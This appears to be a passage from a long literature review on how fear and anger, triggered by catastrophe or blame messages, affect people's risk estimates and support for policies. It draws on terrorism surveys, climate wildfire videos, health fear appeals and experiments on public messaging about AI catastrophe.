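The experiment had no neutral group because, as *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* (Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, 2006) explains, it would have been impossible to make people feel neutral about the attacks so soon afterwards. Without such a group, the researchers could measure only the gap between frightened and angry people. If respondents who had seen no clip would have put a risk at 20%, and the fear group said 26% and the anger group 22%, anger would seem to have lowered the estimate when it had actually raised it, but by less than fear did.

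The survey also changed people's feelings only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 8, average anger was 5.40 in the anger group and 4.82 in the sadness group, a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. People in the sadness group were slightly angrier than they were sad. Nearly everyone in the groups being compared was upset in several ways at once, which probably made any effect of a single emotion look smaller.

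The clips also contained different information, which is a more serious problem. The fear group received a warning about anthrax and, minutes later, answered questions about screening mail and taking antibiotics against anthrax. Even a calm person might give higher estimates after such a warning. Naturally occurring emotions showed the same pattern, which helps a little because those feelings didn't come from the clip, but this is a correlation and could have other causes.

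With about 320 people in each group, a simple comparison between two groups needs a difference of roughly 0.15 standard deviations to reach statistical significance, so the effects were probably at least that large. Effects of that size are common in research on messages, and a message about AI catastrophe could have one without changing most readers' minds.

### Blame and memory in the follow-up studies

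Small and colleagues had five research assistants read what people had written at the start of the survey and record whether each person mentioned a cause of the attacks. The assistants did not know which group each person was in. In the anger group, 73% of people mentioned at least one cause, compared with 37% in the fear group and 33% in the sadness group. About three-quarters of the causes named were the terrorists themselves, 7% were the US government and 4% were lax security.

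The researchers took the causes people named from their answers to the question "What aspect of the terrorist attacks makes you the most angry?" People find it difficult to explain their anger without mentioning a culprit, but they can explain their sadness by describing the victims. The anger group was only slightly angrier than the sadness group but more than twice as likely to name a cause, which suggests that the question caused much of the difference. To show that anger itself makes people look for someone to blame, the researchers would have needed to ask everyone the same question about causes afterwards.

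In earlier laboratory research by Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards, angry people were more likely to attribute an event to individuals, and sad people were more likely to attribute it to circumstances. But in a study by Small and colleagues, the anger group mentioned both kinds of cause more often. Angry readers of a message about Larkfield might therefore blame its managers as well as the lack of regulation or the race between companies, and different laws would address these causes.

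About two-thirds of the original sample answered the survey again at the end of 2002. By then they saw much less risk from terrorism, but Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005), in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, found that they remembered their 2001 estimates as lower than they had been, a form of hindsight bias. Medical News Today (2005) reported that asking them to relive their emotions from that time did not remove the bias. When the researchers induced fear and anger again, fear still raised risk estimates and anger still lowered them, in judgements about both the past and the future.

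These results make it harder to interpret polls that ask people whether they have become more worried about AI. Someone whose fear has faded since the Hugging Face break-in may sincerely say that they were never very worried. Comparing answers that people gave at different times is more reliable than asking them to remember how worried they were.

Fischhoff also told Medical News Today that people who let themselves become angry "may exaggerate the probability of success in anti-terror programs", a lesson that may matter more to campaigners. Low risk estimates and high confidence in a remedy are easy to confuse. An angry person might think an attack unlikely because they expect the government to prevent it, and so strongly support the government's programme. Similarly, an angry reader could think an AI catastrophe unlikely because they expect tough new laws.

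### The 2025 replication

*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first three experiments from *Fear, anger, and risk* more than two decades later, with 780 Americans recruited online. It was a Registered Report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data, so the researchers could not choose their hypotheses or main analyses to suit the results. The replication left out the fourth experiment, the only one that induced emotions, so it tests whether people who are generally angry or fearful judge risks differently, not whether a message that angers or frightens people changes their judgements.

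Participants rated how likely 23 events were to happen to them, compared with other online workers of the same age and gender. The good events included doubling their income and receiving an award, and the bad events included developing cancer and having their car stolen. Participants also answered a version of the disease problem with numbers 1,000 times larger.

The table gives Lu and colleagues' coefficients, converted to standard deviations. Each figure is the change in the outcome when a person's anger or fear is one standard deviation higher, with happiness and the other emotion held constant. Positive numbers mean more optimism or, in the last row, more willingness to gamble.

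| Outcome | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all events | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Optimism about good events | +0.27 | −0.12 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| Optimism about ambiguous events | +0.23 | −0.25 |
| Optimism about unambiguous events | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.14 |
| Willingness to gamble | +0.18 | −0.05 (not significant) |

Fear was associated with pessimism in every row about optimism, as the framework predicts, but not with caution about gambling. Lu and colleagues note that a 2022 meta-analysis of induced emotions by Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers similarly found that anger makes people more willing to take risks but fear has no clear effect.

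Angry people were more optimistic about good events but slightly more pessimistic about bad ones. This contradicts the original paper, which reported the same pattern for both. The pessimism about bad events is closer to the older theory that all unpleasant emotions make people gloomy. The overall score hides this difference because it averages people's optimism about good events with their optimism about bad ones, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.01).

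Even the overall relationship between anger and optimism is positive only after adjusting for fear and happiness, since angry people also tend to be more fearful and less happy. In the raw data, angrier people were less optimistic (r = −0.15), especially about bad events (r = −0.28). The adjusted figure describes someone who is angrier than average but no more fearful or unhappy. It is the right figure for testing the theory, but the raw one is more useful for guessing what the angry people in an audience think.

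The effects were also small. Lu and colleagues chose 0.12 as the smallest correlation they wanted to be able to detect. A reviewer in Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, asked them to discuss their results against that threshold instead of focusing on statistical significance. By that rough standard, the adjusted link between anger and overall optimism is just large enough to matter, but the link between anger and pessimism about bad events is too small.

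An additional test went against the framework's predictions, which are based on certainty and control. Hope, like fear, involves little of either, so hopeful people should have been pessimistic about ambiguous events, but they were optimistic. This may simply be because expecting good things is close to the definition of hope.

### Applying the results to AI catastrophe

The evidence that anger makes people optimistic is weakest for bad events, and an AI catastrophe would be a bad event. If the replication is right, an angry person may be unusually confident of getting a pay rise but no more confident than usual of avoiding a car crash. The overall finding is therefore a poor basis for predicting how anger affects people's estimates of the risk of human extinction.

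In the replication, anger went with optimism about ambiguous events, but this may largely be because most of those events were good ones. When Lu and colleagues re-sorted the list using their own participants' ratings, six of the seven ambiguous events were pleasant, such as a good job offer or marrying someone wealthy, and the seventh was divorce. The finding therefore may not apply to AI catastrophe, which a defender of the framework could call ambiguous because experts disagree about whether anyone could control a very capable system. To separate the effect of ambiguity from the effect of good news, researchers would need a list of disasters that differ in how controllable people think they are.

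The 2001 survey is a better comparison in several ways. Terrorism is a bad event that people cause, the emotions came from the issue itself, and respondents estimated probabilities instead of comparing their chances with other people's. That comparison makes no sense for extinction, which would kill everyone. The survey also gives some support to the idea that anger lowers estimates of a disaster's probability, but only relative to fear, and the two clips contained different information.

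Both studies are compatible with a weaker claim, that fear raises estimates of the risk of disaster and anger raises them less or hardly changes them. In the replication, both angry and fearful people were somewhat pessimistic about bad events, and fear had a slightly larger effect. The national experiment had no neutral group, so the same pattern could explain its result. If the weaker claim is right, a catastrophe message would raise risk estimates more than a blame message, though this would not mean that blame reassures people.

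The effect of anger on risk estimates could still depend on people's beliefs about control. Anger at Larkfield's managers gives a reader reason for optimism only if she thinks that some company could control such a model. An experiment could test this by telling half of the participants that Larkfield's safeguards work when switched on, and the other half that engineers doubt they would have worked. The framework predicts that anger will lower risk estimates mainly among participants told that the safeguards work. The experiment could also ask separately how likely a catastrophe is if governments do nothing and if they pass strict laws, because an angry reader might think it likely in the first case but unlikely in the second.

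## Experiments on fear, anger and policy preferences outside AI

People who come to see a risk as greater don't necessarily want stricter laws. Someone may become more worried about wildfires and still oppose a carbon tax, because they doubt that it would help or don't want to pay it. So researchers also ask about policies directly. The closest parallel to comparing catastrophe messages with blame messages comes from research on climate change, in which a video that blamed a company changed people's opinions more than a video that only showed the danger. It is less clear that anger was the reason, and fear had a larger role in surveys about climate change and experiments on health messages.

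### The wildfire experiment

Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions and Policy Views*, ran an online experiment in the United States in November and December 2024, randomly assigning people to four groups. One group watched a one-minute video about climate disasters, with dramatic music and footage of a woman trapped in her car during a forest fire. The video blamed nobody. A second group watched a video about a fire that started because PG&E, a California electricity company, had failed to maintain ageing equipment. Viewers saw the destruction and the victims, and learned that the company had faced 84 homicide charges. A third group saw calm footage of lakes, mountains and lavender fields, and a control group saw no video.

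Algan and colleagues call the two wildfire videos the fear and anger treatments. The names "danger video" and "blame video" describe only their content.

Everyone then answered questions about climate change, and the researchers combined the answers into four indices. Each index adds up answers on a common scale, so an index with more questions can produce larger numbers. The table compares each video with the control group. The margins of error come from the standard errors in the draft.

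| Index | Danger video | Blame video | Effect of blame video as a share of the gap between Harris and Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitudes, such as whether humans cause climate change | 0.05 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.20 | 22% |
| Climate policies, such as a ban on combustion-engine cars | 0.17 ± 0.47 | 0.72 ± 0.47 | 12% |
| Redistributive climate policies, such as a carbon tax on the rich | 0.10 ± 0.16 | 0.25 ± 0.16 | 16% |
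| Private action, such as eating less meat | 0.13 ± 0.16 | 0.23 ± 0.16 | 24% |

The blame video changed all four indices, while the danger video had no significant effect on any of them. A newer version of the paper, *The Rise of Anger* (2026), reaches the same conclusion and reports that fear had "no detectable effect" on climate policy views.

Stating the effects as percentages of the gap between Harris and Trump voters makes them look larger than they were. If 80% of Harris voters and 30% of Trump voters supported a policy, 12% of the gap would be six percentage points. The climate policy index covers eight questions, and the blame video raised support by about 0.09 standard deviations on the average question. That would make the average viewer more supportive than roughly 54% of the control group. The percentages also depend on how much the two groups disagree. The figure for private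 action is twice the figure for climate policies partly because voters are less divided over eating meat than over the Paris Agreement.

The blame video had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level on three of the eight policy questions. Viewers were more likely to support US participation in the Paris Agreement, a ban on combustion-engine cars and paying more for renewable electricity. The effects on support for a carbon tax and for policies to promote electric cars were significant only at the 10% level.

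The July 2025 draft, which the researchers marked as incomplete, gives this experiment's sample size as 6,366 in the text and 5,390 in the tables. The main results use only about 2,990 people, or around 750 per group if the groups were equal. The draft doesn't explain the difference. Its introduction mentions additional videos with plain facts about climate change, so the remaining participants may have watched those.

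The researchers also removed people who had not watched a whole video or could not identify what it was about. Those checks could not exclude anyone in the control group. The people who remained in the video groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested than the control group, although Algan and colleagues report only small differences in who dropped out. This possible difference matters less when comparing the two wildfire videos.

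That comparison is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the blame video clearly beat the danger video on general attitudes but had only a borderline lead on climate policies. The differences on the other two indices were within the margin of error.

The danger video also made people more likely to say that they were willing to take fewer flights themselves (by 0.10 standard deviations) and that everyone should fly less (by 0.16, compared with 0.13 for the blame video). The question about everyone flying less doesn't seem to be part of the private action index, because the index figures match the sum of the other two questions.

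### Whether anger made the difference

Algan and colleagues attribute the effects of the blame video to anger. The videos did produce different feelings, but neither produced only one. These are the changes compared with the control group, in standard deviations:

| Feeling | Danger video | Blame video |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.55 | +1.29 |
| Fear | +1.18 | +0.51 |
| Disgust | +0.23 | +1.26 |
| Sadness | +1.29 | +1.22 |
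| Surprise | −0.17 | +0.38 |

Sadness is an unlikely explanation, since both videos raised it about equally. Disgust is harder to rule out, because the blame video raised disgust almost as much as anger, and the two videos differed more on disgust than on anger.

A link between anger and voting can reflect other feelings. *Does Anger Drive Populism?* (Ali, Desmet and Wacziarg, 2023) found that angrier US counties voted more for populist candidates in 2016. But anger had no separate link with the vote after accounting for other negative emotions and life satisfaction.

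The wildfire experiment's results fit an explanation based on anger, but they fit one based on disgust just as well. The danger video raised anger 43% as much as the blame video did. If opinions changed only because of anger, and in proportion to it, the danger video should have moved the climate policy index by about 0.31. The observed change was 0.17, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The same calculation for disgust predicts a change of 0.13.

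The timing of the questions adds to the uncertainty, because participants rated their feelings only after they had answered the policy questions and watched another video. The ratings don't show how angry people were when they gave their views on policy. The second blame video described how PG&E had received a minimal fine and how a state regulator had withheld evidence that would have helped prosecutors. Much of the material about government favouritism therefore came too late to affect those views, although the first video had touched on government corruption.

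Viewers of the blame video also learned who was at fault. That matters less here than in most blame messages, because badly maintained equipment is not much of a reason to join the Paris Agreement. If anything, it suggests that this fire had a cause other than climate change. Yet people who saw the video were more likely to believe that humans are the main cause of climate change, by 0.21 standard deviations. Anger could explain that, or viewers who had just watched a company start a disaster may have found it easier to think of humans as the cause of climate change too.

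The blame video also differed from the danger video in describing a preventable disaster, since somebody could have replaced the equipment. The danger video showed people who seemed beyond help and offered no way to prevent the next fire. In Witte's model, that would lead viewers to control their fear instead of the danger. The blame video may have worked better because it left viewers with a stronger sense that someone could do something to prevent fires.

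People who watched the calm video were less angry than the control group, yet the video raised the index of general climate attitudes by 0.26, about two-thirds as much as the blame video did. Part of the blame video's apparent effect may therefore come from watching a video at all, since the control group watched none.

To separate these explanations, researchers could present PG&E's neglect in two versions, one a dry inspection report and the other an account that includes the victims and the homicide charges. If both versions changed opinions equally but only one made people angry, the information would explain the change better than anger. Researchers could also add the same sentence about preventing fires to the danger video and the blame video, so that both offered viewers some hope.

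### Policies that had nothing to do with the fire

In an earlier experiment, which ended just before the 2024 election, Algan and colleagues used the blame videos to test whether negative emotions affect opinions on unrelated subjects, such as trade and immigration. The main comparison involved about 2,160 people.

Participants in the negative group became more pessimistic about trade, by 48% of the gap between Trump and Harris voters. Their support rose by about 15% of the gap for protectionist policies, 14% for immigration restrictions and 11% for redistribution. Their attitudes to democracy did not become more populist.

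These effects don't follow party lines. The same treatment increased support for trade restrictions, which Trump voters tend to favour, and for higher corporate taxes, which Harris voters tend to favour. This may be because angry people become more receptive to any policy aimed at a plausible culprit, such as a foreign competitor or a big company, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

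As well as showing videos, the researchers asked the negative group what made them "really angry and revolted" about trade with countries such as China before asking for their views on trade. The control group answered a neutral question that didn't mention China. A separate group answered the questions about anger without seeing the videos. Their views of trade worsened about half as much as those of the main negative group, although they reported being only slightly angrier than the control group. Some of the effect on views of trade may therefore come from thinking about China rather than from anger.

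The angry questions alone had no effect on support for redistribution. Support rose only when people had also seen the videos, which made them more favourable to a higher minimum tax on corporations. They may have been reacting to what they had learned about corporations from watching a company escape with a small fine. The experiment had no video about danger, so it can't show whether fear would have had the same effects.

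Both experiments measured opinions within minutes. In conference slides, Algan and colleagues wrote that the effects are probably short-lived, but that this doesn't matter much if public debate keeps provoking the same emotions. By that reasoning, the effect of a single campaign advert would probably fade before a vote three weeks later, while daily news about a scandal could keep renewing it.

### Sharing angry posts

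Algan and colleagues also examined about 110,000 posts by the official Twitter accounts of the two main US parties. Angry posts received 37% more retweets than posts with no emotion, after controlling for account, month and topic. Fearful posts had no advantage. Among the general public's posts about climate change, angry posts received about 50% more retweets and fearful posts about 19% more. *The Rise of Anger* reports an advantage of around 60% for angry posts by members of Congress or by voters.

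Nobody randomised the emotion in these posts. A party may write angrily when a scandal breaks, and people may share the post because of the scandal. Retweets also come largely from followers, who already tend to agree with the party. A campaign that chose its most-shared messages would probably choose angry ones, whether or not they changed anyone's mind about a policy.

### Punishment for medical errors

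The wildfire experiment didn't measure support for a larger fine for PG&E or prison for its managers, so it can't show whether anger increases demand for punishment more than demand for prevention. A smaller online experiment about medical errors separately measured support for punitive policies and for remedial ones, which aim to fix the problem and are close to precautionary policies.

An experimenter randomly assigned 245 people to messages designed to provoke either anger or fear about medical errors. Some messages described a particular case, and others described the general problem. The anger messages led to more negative attitudes towards the health professionals involved and more support for punitive policies. The experimenter had expected the fear messages to raise people's estimates of the risk and their support for remedial policies, but they raised neither.

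Anger did not lower risk estimates either, contrary to the appraisal-tendency framework. Among people who read about the general problem, the anger message raised estimates of the risk, apparently by making readers angry. People who became angrier also supported remedial policies more. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a blame message could increase support for prevention as well as punishment. In the national experiment on terrorism, by contrast, angry and frightened people favoured different policies.

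The evidence for these extra effects of anger comes from mediation analysis, so it is weaker than the evidence on punitive policies. The sample was also small, with about 120 people per emotion. This gives a margin of error of about 0.25 standard deviations for a comparison, so the experiment could have missed effects of the size that Algan and colleagues found. All four groups received an emotional message, so the experiment compared anger with fear, not with a neutral account of the same errors.

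### Fear, dread and anger in climate surveys

Surveys that measure people's existing feelings about climate change give fear a much larger role than the wildfire experiment does. Myers, Roser-Renouf and Leiserowitz (2024), in *Emotional signatures of climate policy support*, combined 15 national surveys of 16,605 American adults from 2010 to 2022. Respondents rated how strongly they felt various emotions when they thought about global warming. They also gave their views on four kinds of policy:

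- regulation, such as treating carbon dioxide as a pollutant
- personally costly policies, such as a scheme that would add $15 a month to household energy bills
- proactive policies, such as generating renewable energy on public land
- climate justice policies, such as funding for communities that suffer most from pollution

Of the five emotions in the study, fear had the strongest link with support for all four kinds of policy, even after the researchers accounted for political ideology. The link was strongest for regulation. Anger was most closely linked to the personally costly policies, although Myers and colleagues had expected it to be most closely linked to regulation, on the theory that angry people want to punish polluters. The researchers suggest this may be because they did not ask whom people were angry with. People angry with an oil company may want to regulate it, while those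 angry with their own generation may be willing to pay higher bills.

These results are correlational, so they don't directly contradict the wildfire experiment, which used a one-minute video to test whether a small, immediate increase in fear changes opinions. Fear may increase support for regulation only when it lasts for months or years, but neither study could show this.

Fear may also need to be separated from dread. Gradidge (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, analysed answers from 418 people in the UK who rated how strongly they currently felt each of ten emotions. Those who felt more fear were more supportive of climate policies (coefficient 0.20), and those who felt more dread were less supportive (−0.24). Anger had no reliable link with policy support. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* describes dread as an overwhelming form of fear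 that comes with a sense of inevitability, and quotes the lead author's advice that campaigns evoke "manageable levels of fear".

The study is too weak to support that advice. Fear and dread usually go together, so the analysis in effect compares people who feel equal dread but different amounts of fear, which is unusual. The ten emotions together explained only about 5% of the variation in policy support. The study also tested each emotion against three outcomes, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results in those 30 tests. The study found three. The third was a link between anger and how much participants did of a tedious online task to have trees planted, but the ten emotions together did not predict that outcome.

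Gradidge treats the feelings as incidental, but participants reported them at the end of a survey about climate policy. Most had also just taken part in one of 11 exercises designed to encourage climate action. Some of their dread was probably about the climate, and some people may have felt more of it because they thought the policies hopeless. According to *Stable Beliefs, Shifting Emotions* (2026), few experiments have tested whether inducing feelings in an unrelated context changes support for climate policy.

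Surveys also show that people can be angry about climate change for reasons other than inaction. PsyPost reports on a correlational study in which anger was the strongest emotional predictor of activism and was also associated with support for climate policy. However, about 10% of the responses expressed what the researchers called contrarian anger, from people who doubted that the problem was serious or resented the measures against it. If a survey measured only how angry people were, including these responses would weaken the measured link between anger and support for climate policy.

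### Fear appeals about health

Health researchers have tested fear appeals far more often than climate researchers have. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of d = 0.29 on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, about three times the blame video's effect on the average climate policy question.

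Messages that included a statement designed to raise efficacy had a larger average effect (about 0.43) than messages without one (0.21). This is broadly what Witte's model predicts. The model also predicts that a frightening message with no credible remedy can backfire, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which that happened.

They also found that raising the level of fear in a message from moderate to high made no measurable difference. The advice to keep fear "manageable" assumes that too much fear makes people give up, and this result counts against that assumption. A campaign might gain nothing by making its message more frightening, but the evidence from health gives little reason to think it would lose support.

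One weakness of comparing messages with and without efficacy statements is that the messages mostly come from different studies. Studies that included a statement may also have dealt with easier behaviours or used better messages.

### From health behaviour to public policy

The danger video's effects were well below those averages. Its largest effect on policy preferences was to raise support for a carbon tax by 0.07 standard deviations. Even the top of the margin of error, about 0.17, is below the average effect of health messages without an efficacy statement. The experiment had enough participants to detect an effect as large as the typical one in health, so sample size can't fully explain the weak result.

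One likely reason is that health messages usually recommend a specific action, and researchers then ask about that action. For example, people read a leaflet about skin cancer that recommends sunscreen, then say whether they intend to use it. The danger video recommended nothing, and viewers then answered questions about eight policies. They had to work out for themselves that a carbon tax might reduce the number of fires. A video that showed the fire, proposed one policy and explained how it would help would be closer to a health message.

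Efficacy is also harder to establish in politics. A carbon tax does little unless it becomes law, companies obey it and other countries reduce their emissions too. A leaflet can show people how to use a condom, but not whether China will keep an agreement. People may accept that a policy would work in principle but doubt that it will be carried out.

Policies also have opponents, whereas almost nobody wants skin cancer and one person's use of sunscreen doesn't burden anyone else. Climate policies raise some people's bills and threaten others' jobs, and political parties tell their supporters what to think about them. In the wildfire experiment, Trump voters were almost one standard deviation less supportive of the Paris Agreement than Harris voters, a gap about eight times as large as the effect of the blame video. Many people already have a position on such issues and won't change it after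 watching a frightening one-minute video.

Fear may also work better for policy than for health. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear had larger effects on things people need to do only once, such as getting a vaccination, than on habits they have to keep up, such as exercise. Expressing support for a law in a survey, or signing a petition for it, is also a single act.

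## Experiments with catastrophe messages about AI

Catastrophe messages make people more worried about AI, whether they read a whole article or a few headlines. The effect on policy preferences is less clear, because few experiments have asked about particular policies. There is even less evidence that these messages lead people to act.

### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

One of the earliest experiments is still the most useful for comparing regulation with a pause. A master's student at the University of Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. The policy questions came from a 2023 poll. Each article explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because nobody could control them. The fear article covered only the dangers. The hope article paid more attention to promising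 ways of reducing them, and the mixed article began with the dangers and ended hopefully.

All three were catastrophe messages, so the experiment tested what happens when a writer adds hope to a warning. It had no blame message.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating of existential risk from AI (the risk that it wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity), from 1 to 7 | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
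| Support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant differences between them |
| Support for a six-month pause on certain kinds of AI development | Highest after the fear article |
| Intention to read about AI risk or discuss it in the next six months | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear article and the hope article |

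The fear article changed answers at both ends of the risk scale. Among people who read it, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people per group, that is roughly 27 people compared with 6, and the margin of error on the difference of seven percentage points is about 3.6 points. The share who rated the risk as extremely low was a third of the control group's.

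Participants also reported how the article had made them feel, and the student used mediation analysis to trace the effects. Fear appeared to be the main reason risk ratings rose. People also found the fear article less believable, which limited the increase.

Support for a regulator was highest after the hope article, though not significantly so. The student's analysis suggests that credibility and efficacy explain this, because readers of the hope article were more confident that regulation would work. Hopeful feelings don't seem to be the reason, since people who felt more afraid were also more supportive. The efficacy finding fits Witte's model, but the fear article, which covered only the dangers, did not backfire. It still raised both risk ratings and support for a regulator.

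People who felt more hopeful supported a pause less, perhaps because reading about progress in AI safety had given them less reason to want one. If so, to raise efficacy, a campaign for a pause would have to persuade people that a pause itself would work, because general optimism about AI safety could reduce their support.

These explanations are tentative because the student did not randomise the feelings or the beliefs about efficacy. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, so any other difference between the articles could have affected the results. The student acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asked readers to treat the findings with caution.

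### What a sample of 1,200 can show

It would be easy to conclude that the three articles work equally well at building support for a regulator. But an experiment with 300 people per group could easily miss a difference that matters. The smallest difference it can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is roughly

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 / people per group)

The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers. The first, 1.96, is the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. The second, 0.84, is the extra distance that gives the experiment an 80% chance of passing that threshold, which researchers call 80% power. With 300 people per group,

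2.8 × √(2 / 300) ≈ 0.23

Suppose the hope article actually raises support for a regulator by 0.3 standard deviations and the fear article by 0.2. The hope article would then be one and a half times as effective, but an experiment of this size would produce a significant difference only about 23% of the time. The student would have needed about 1,570 people per group to raise that to 80%. The difference of 0.1 standard deviations is worth detecting because it is about as large as the entire effect of the PG&E blame video on the average climate policy question.

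A very large difference between the articles' effects is unlikely, because the experiment would probably have detected one much larger than a third of a standard deviation.

### Do catastrophe messages distract from present harms?

Some critics of catastrophe messages, including the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If they are right, a campaign about extinction could weaken support for laws against those harms.

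*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for 1,500 people in the UK who took part in the second experiment. Some people read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

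The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's answers compared with the control group. A dash means the article reports no result for that experiment.

| Belief | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
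| Immediate harms are likely in the next ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means not significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The adjustment is necessary because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and at the 5% level chance alone would make three or four of them look true.

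The only result that supports the critics is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which the larger third experiment did not reproduce. The p-value from the third experiment implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The headlines may even have made people slightly more worried about immediate harms, as they did in the first experiment.

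The ratings don't fully answer the critics, though. A respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a legislature that spends time on extinction has less time for deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, about AI policies, but their article concentrates on beliefs about risk. It shows that catastrophe headlines leave people's other worries about AI largely intact, but not how the headlines affect support for particular laws.

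In the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as roughly equal, even though extinction would be far worse than widespread job losses or misinformation. People may give any serious harm a high score on a ten-point scale, which would leave little room to rate extinction higher.

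### Articles about ordinary risks

Messages about less extreme dangers also change people's views of AI. In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University randomly assigned Americans to read a mock news article about the risks of AI, one about its benefits, or no article. Both articles were about 400 words long and covered subjects such as jobs, health care and education. The risk article was closer to a list of everyday drawbacks than to a catastrophe message. It warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write.

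On a seven-point scale, people who read the risk article were 0.80 points more negative about AI's effects on daily life than the control group, and 0.67 points more inclined to think its risks outweigh its benefits. But they rated federal regulation as only 0.21 points more important, which the reported p-value suggests is about 0.12 standard deviations. The benefit article made people more positive about AI without reducing support for regulation, so people can apparently like AI and still want it regulated.

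The survey asked whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, and agreement rose by 0.31 points after the risk article. This precautionary idea could imply a long delay, but the survey did not ask about a pause. The same article made people 0.22 points more inclined to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. That question wasn't about AI labs, so the result only hints at how warnings might affect trust in them.

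As in the wildfire experiment, attention checks may have made the groups less comparable. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group ended with 1,330 people and the risk group with 877. If the two groups started out the same size, about a third of the people assigned to the risk article dropped out or failed a check.

A much shorter warning had a much smaller effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, some participants read a single sentence about dangers that could include the end of humanity. Among them, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read neither a warning nor a promise. The researchers also showed some people pictures of menacing robots from films, but the pictures made no difference.

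### What makes a catastrophe believable

The Oxford experiment suggests that a frightening article loses some of its effect because people doubt it. Citing experts may be a poor way to overcome such doubts, though campaigners often try it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 survey that tested separate arguments for existential risk. The argument from expert opinion did least to raise people's estimates of the risk. The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as events moving too fast or people acquiring tools capable of catastrophic harm.

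None of the arguments had much effect. According to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, estimates rose only slightly more often than they fell in the largest round, which left out counterarguments. An irrelevant argument, included as a control, produced similar results, so some of the apparent effect of the serious arguments may have come from people answering the same question twice.

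Vivid stories about individual victims seem to raise concern slightly more than statistics do. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people from the US, the UK and Australia read a short story about one AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot or a biased facial recognition system. Each story had one version that followed an individual victim and another that gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Concern rose after both versions, but it rose 0.06 points more after the stories about individuals, with a margin of error almost as large as that difference.

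Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and in a mediation analysis vividness accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. The stories did not seem to work by making the risk feel more controllable. Catastrophe messages have no real victims to describe, because nobody has yet died in an AI takeover, but an invented victim may be good enough. The most compelling story in the study was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one set in the future.

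In summer 2026, campaigners could point to a real event, the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups, in July and August. Participants turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listened to scripts about AI risk. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

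For the second round, the researchers replaced those warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

The comparison is suggestive, but it was not randomised. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and adding an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction. The new material is also hard to classify, because the break-in makes a catastrophe more believable but also gives people somebody to blame.

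Engagious found that people supported six proposed policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for crises, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. These doubts are all about whether the policies would work, and making the danger sound worse would not address them.

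### Before and after a talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions.

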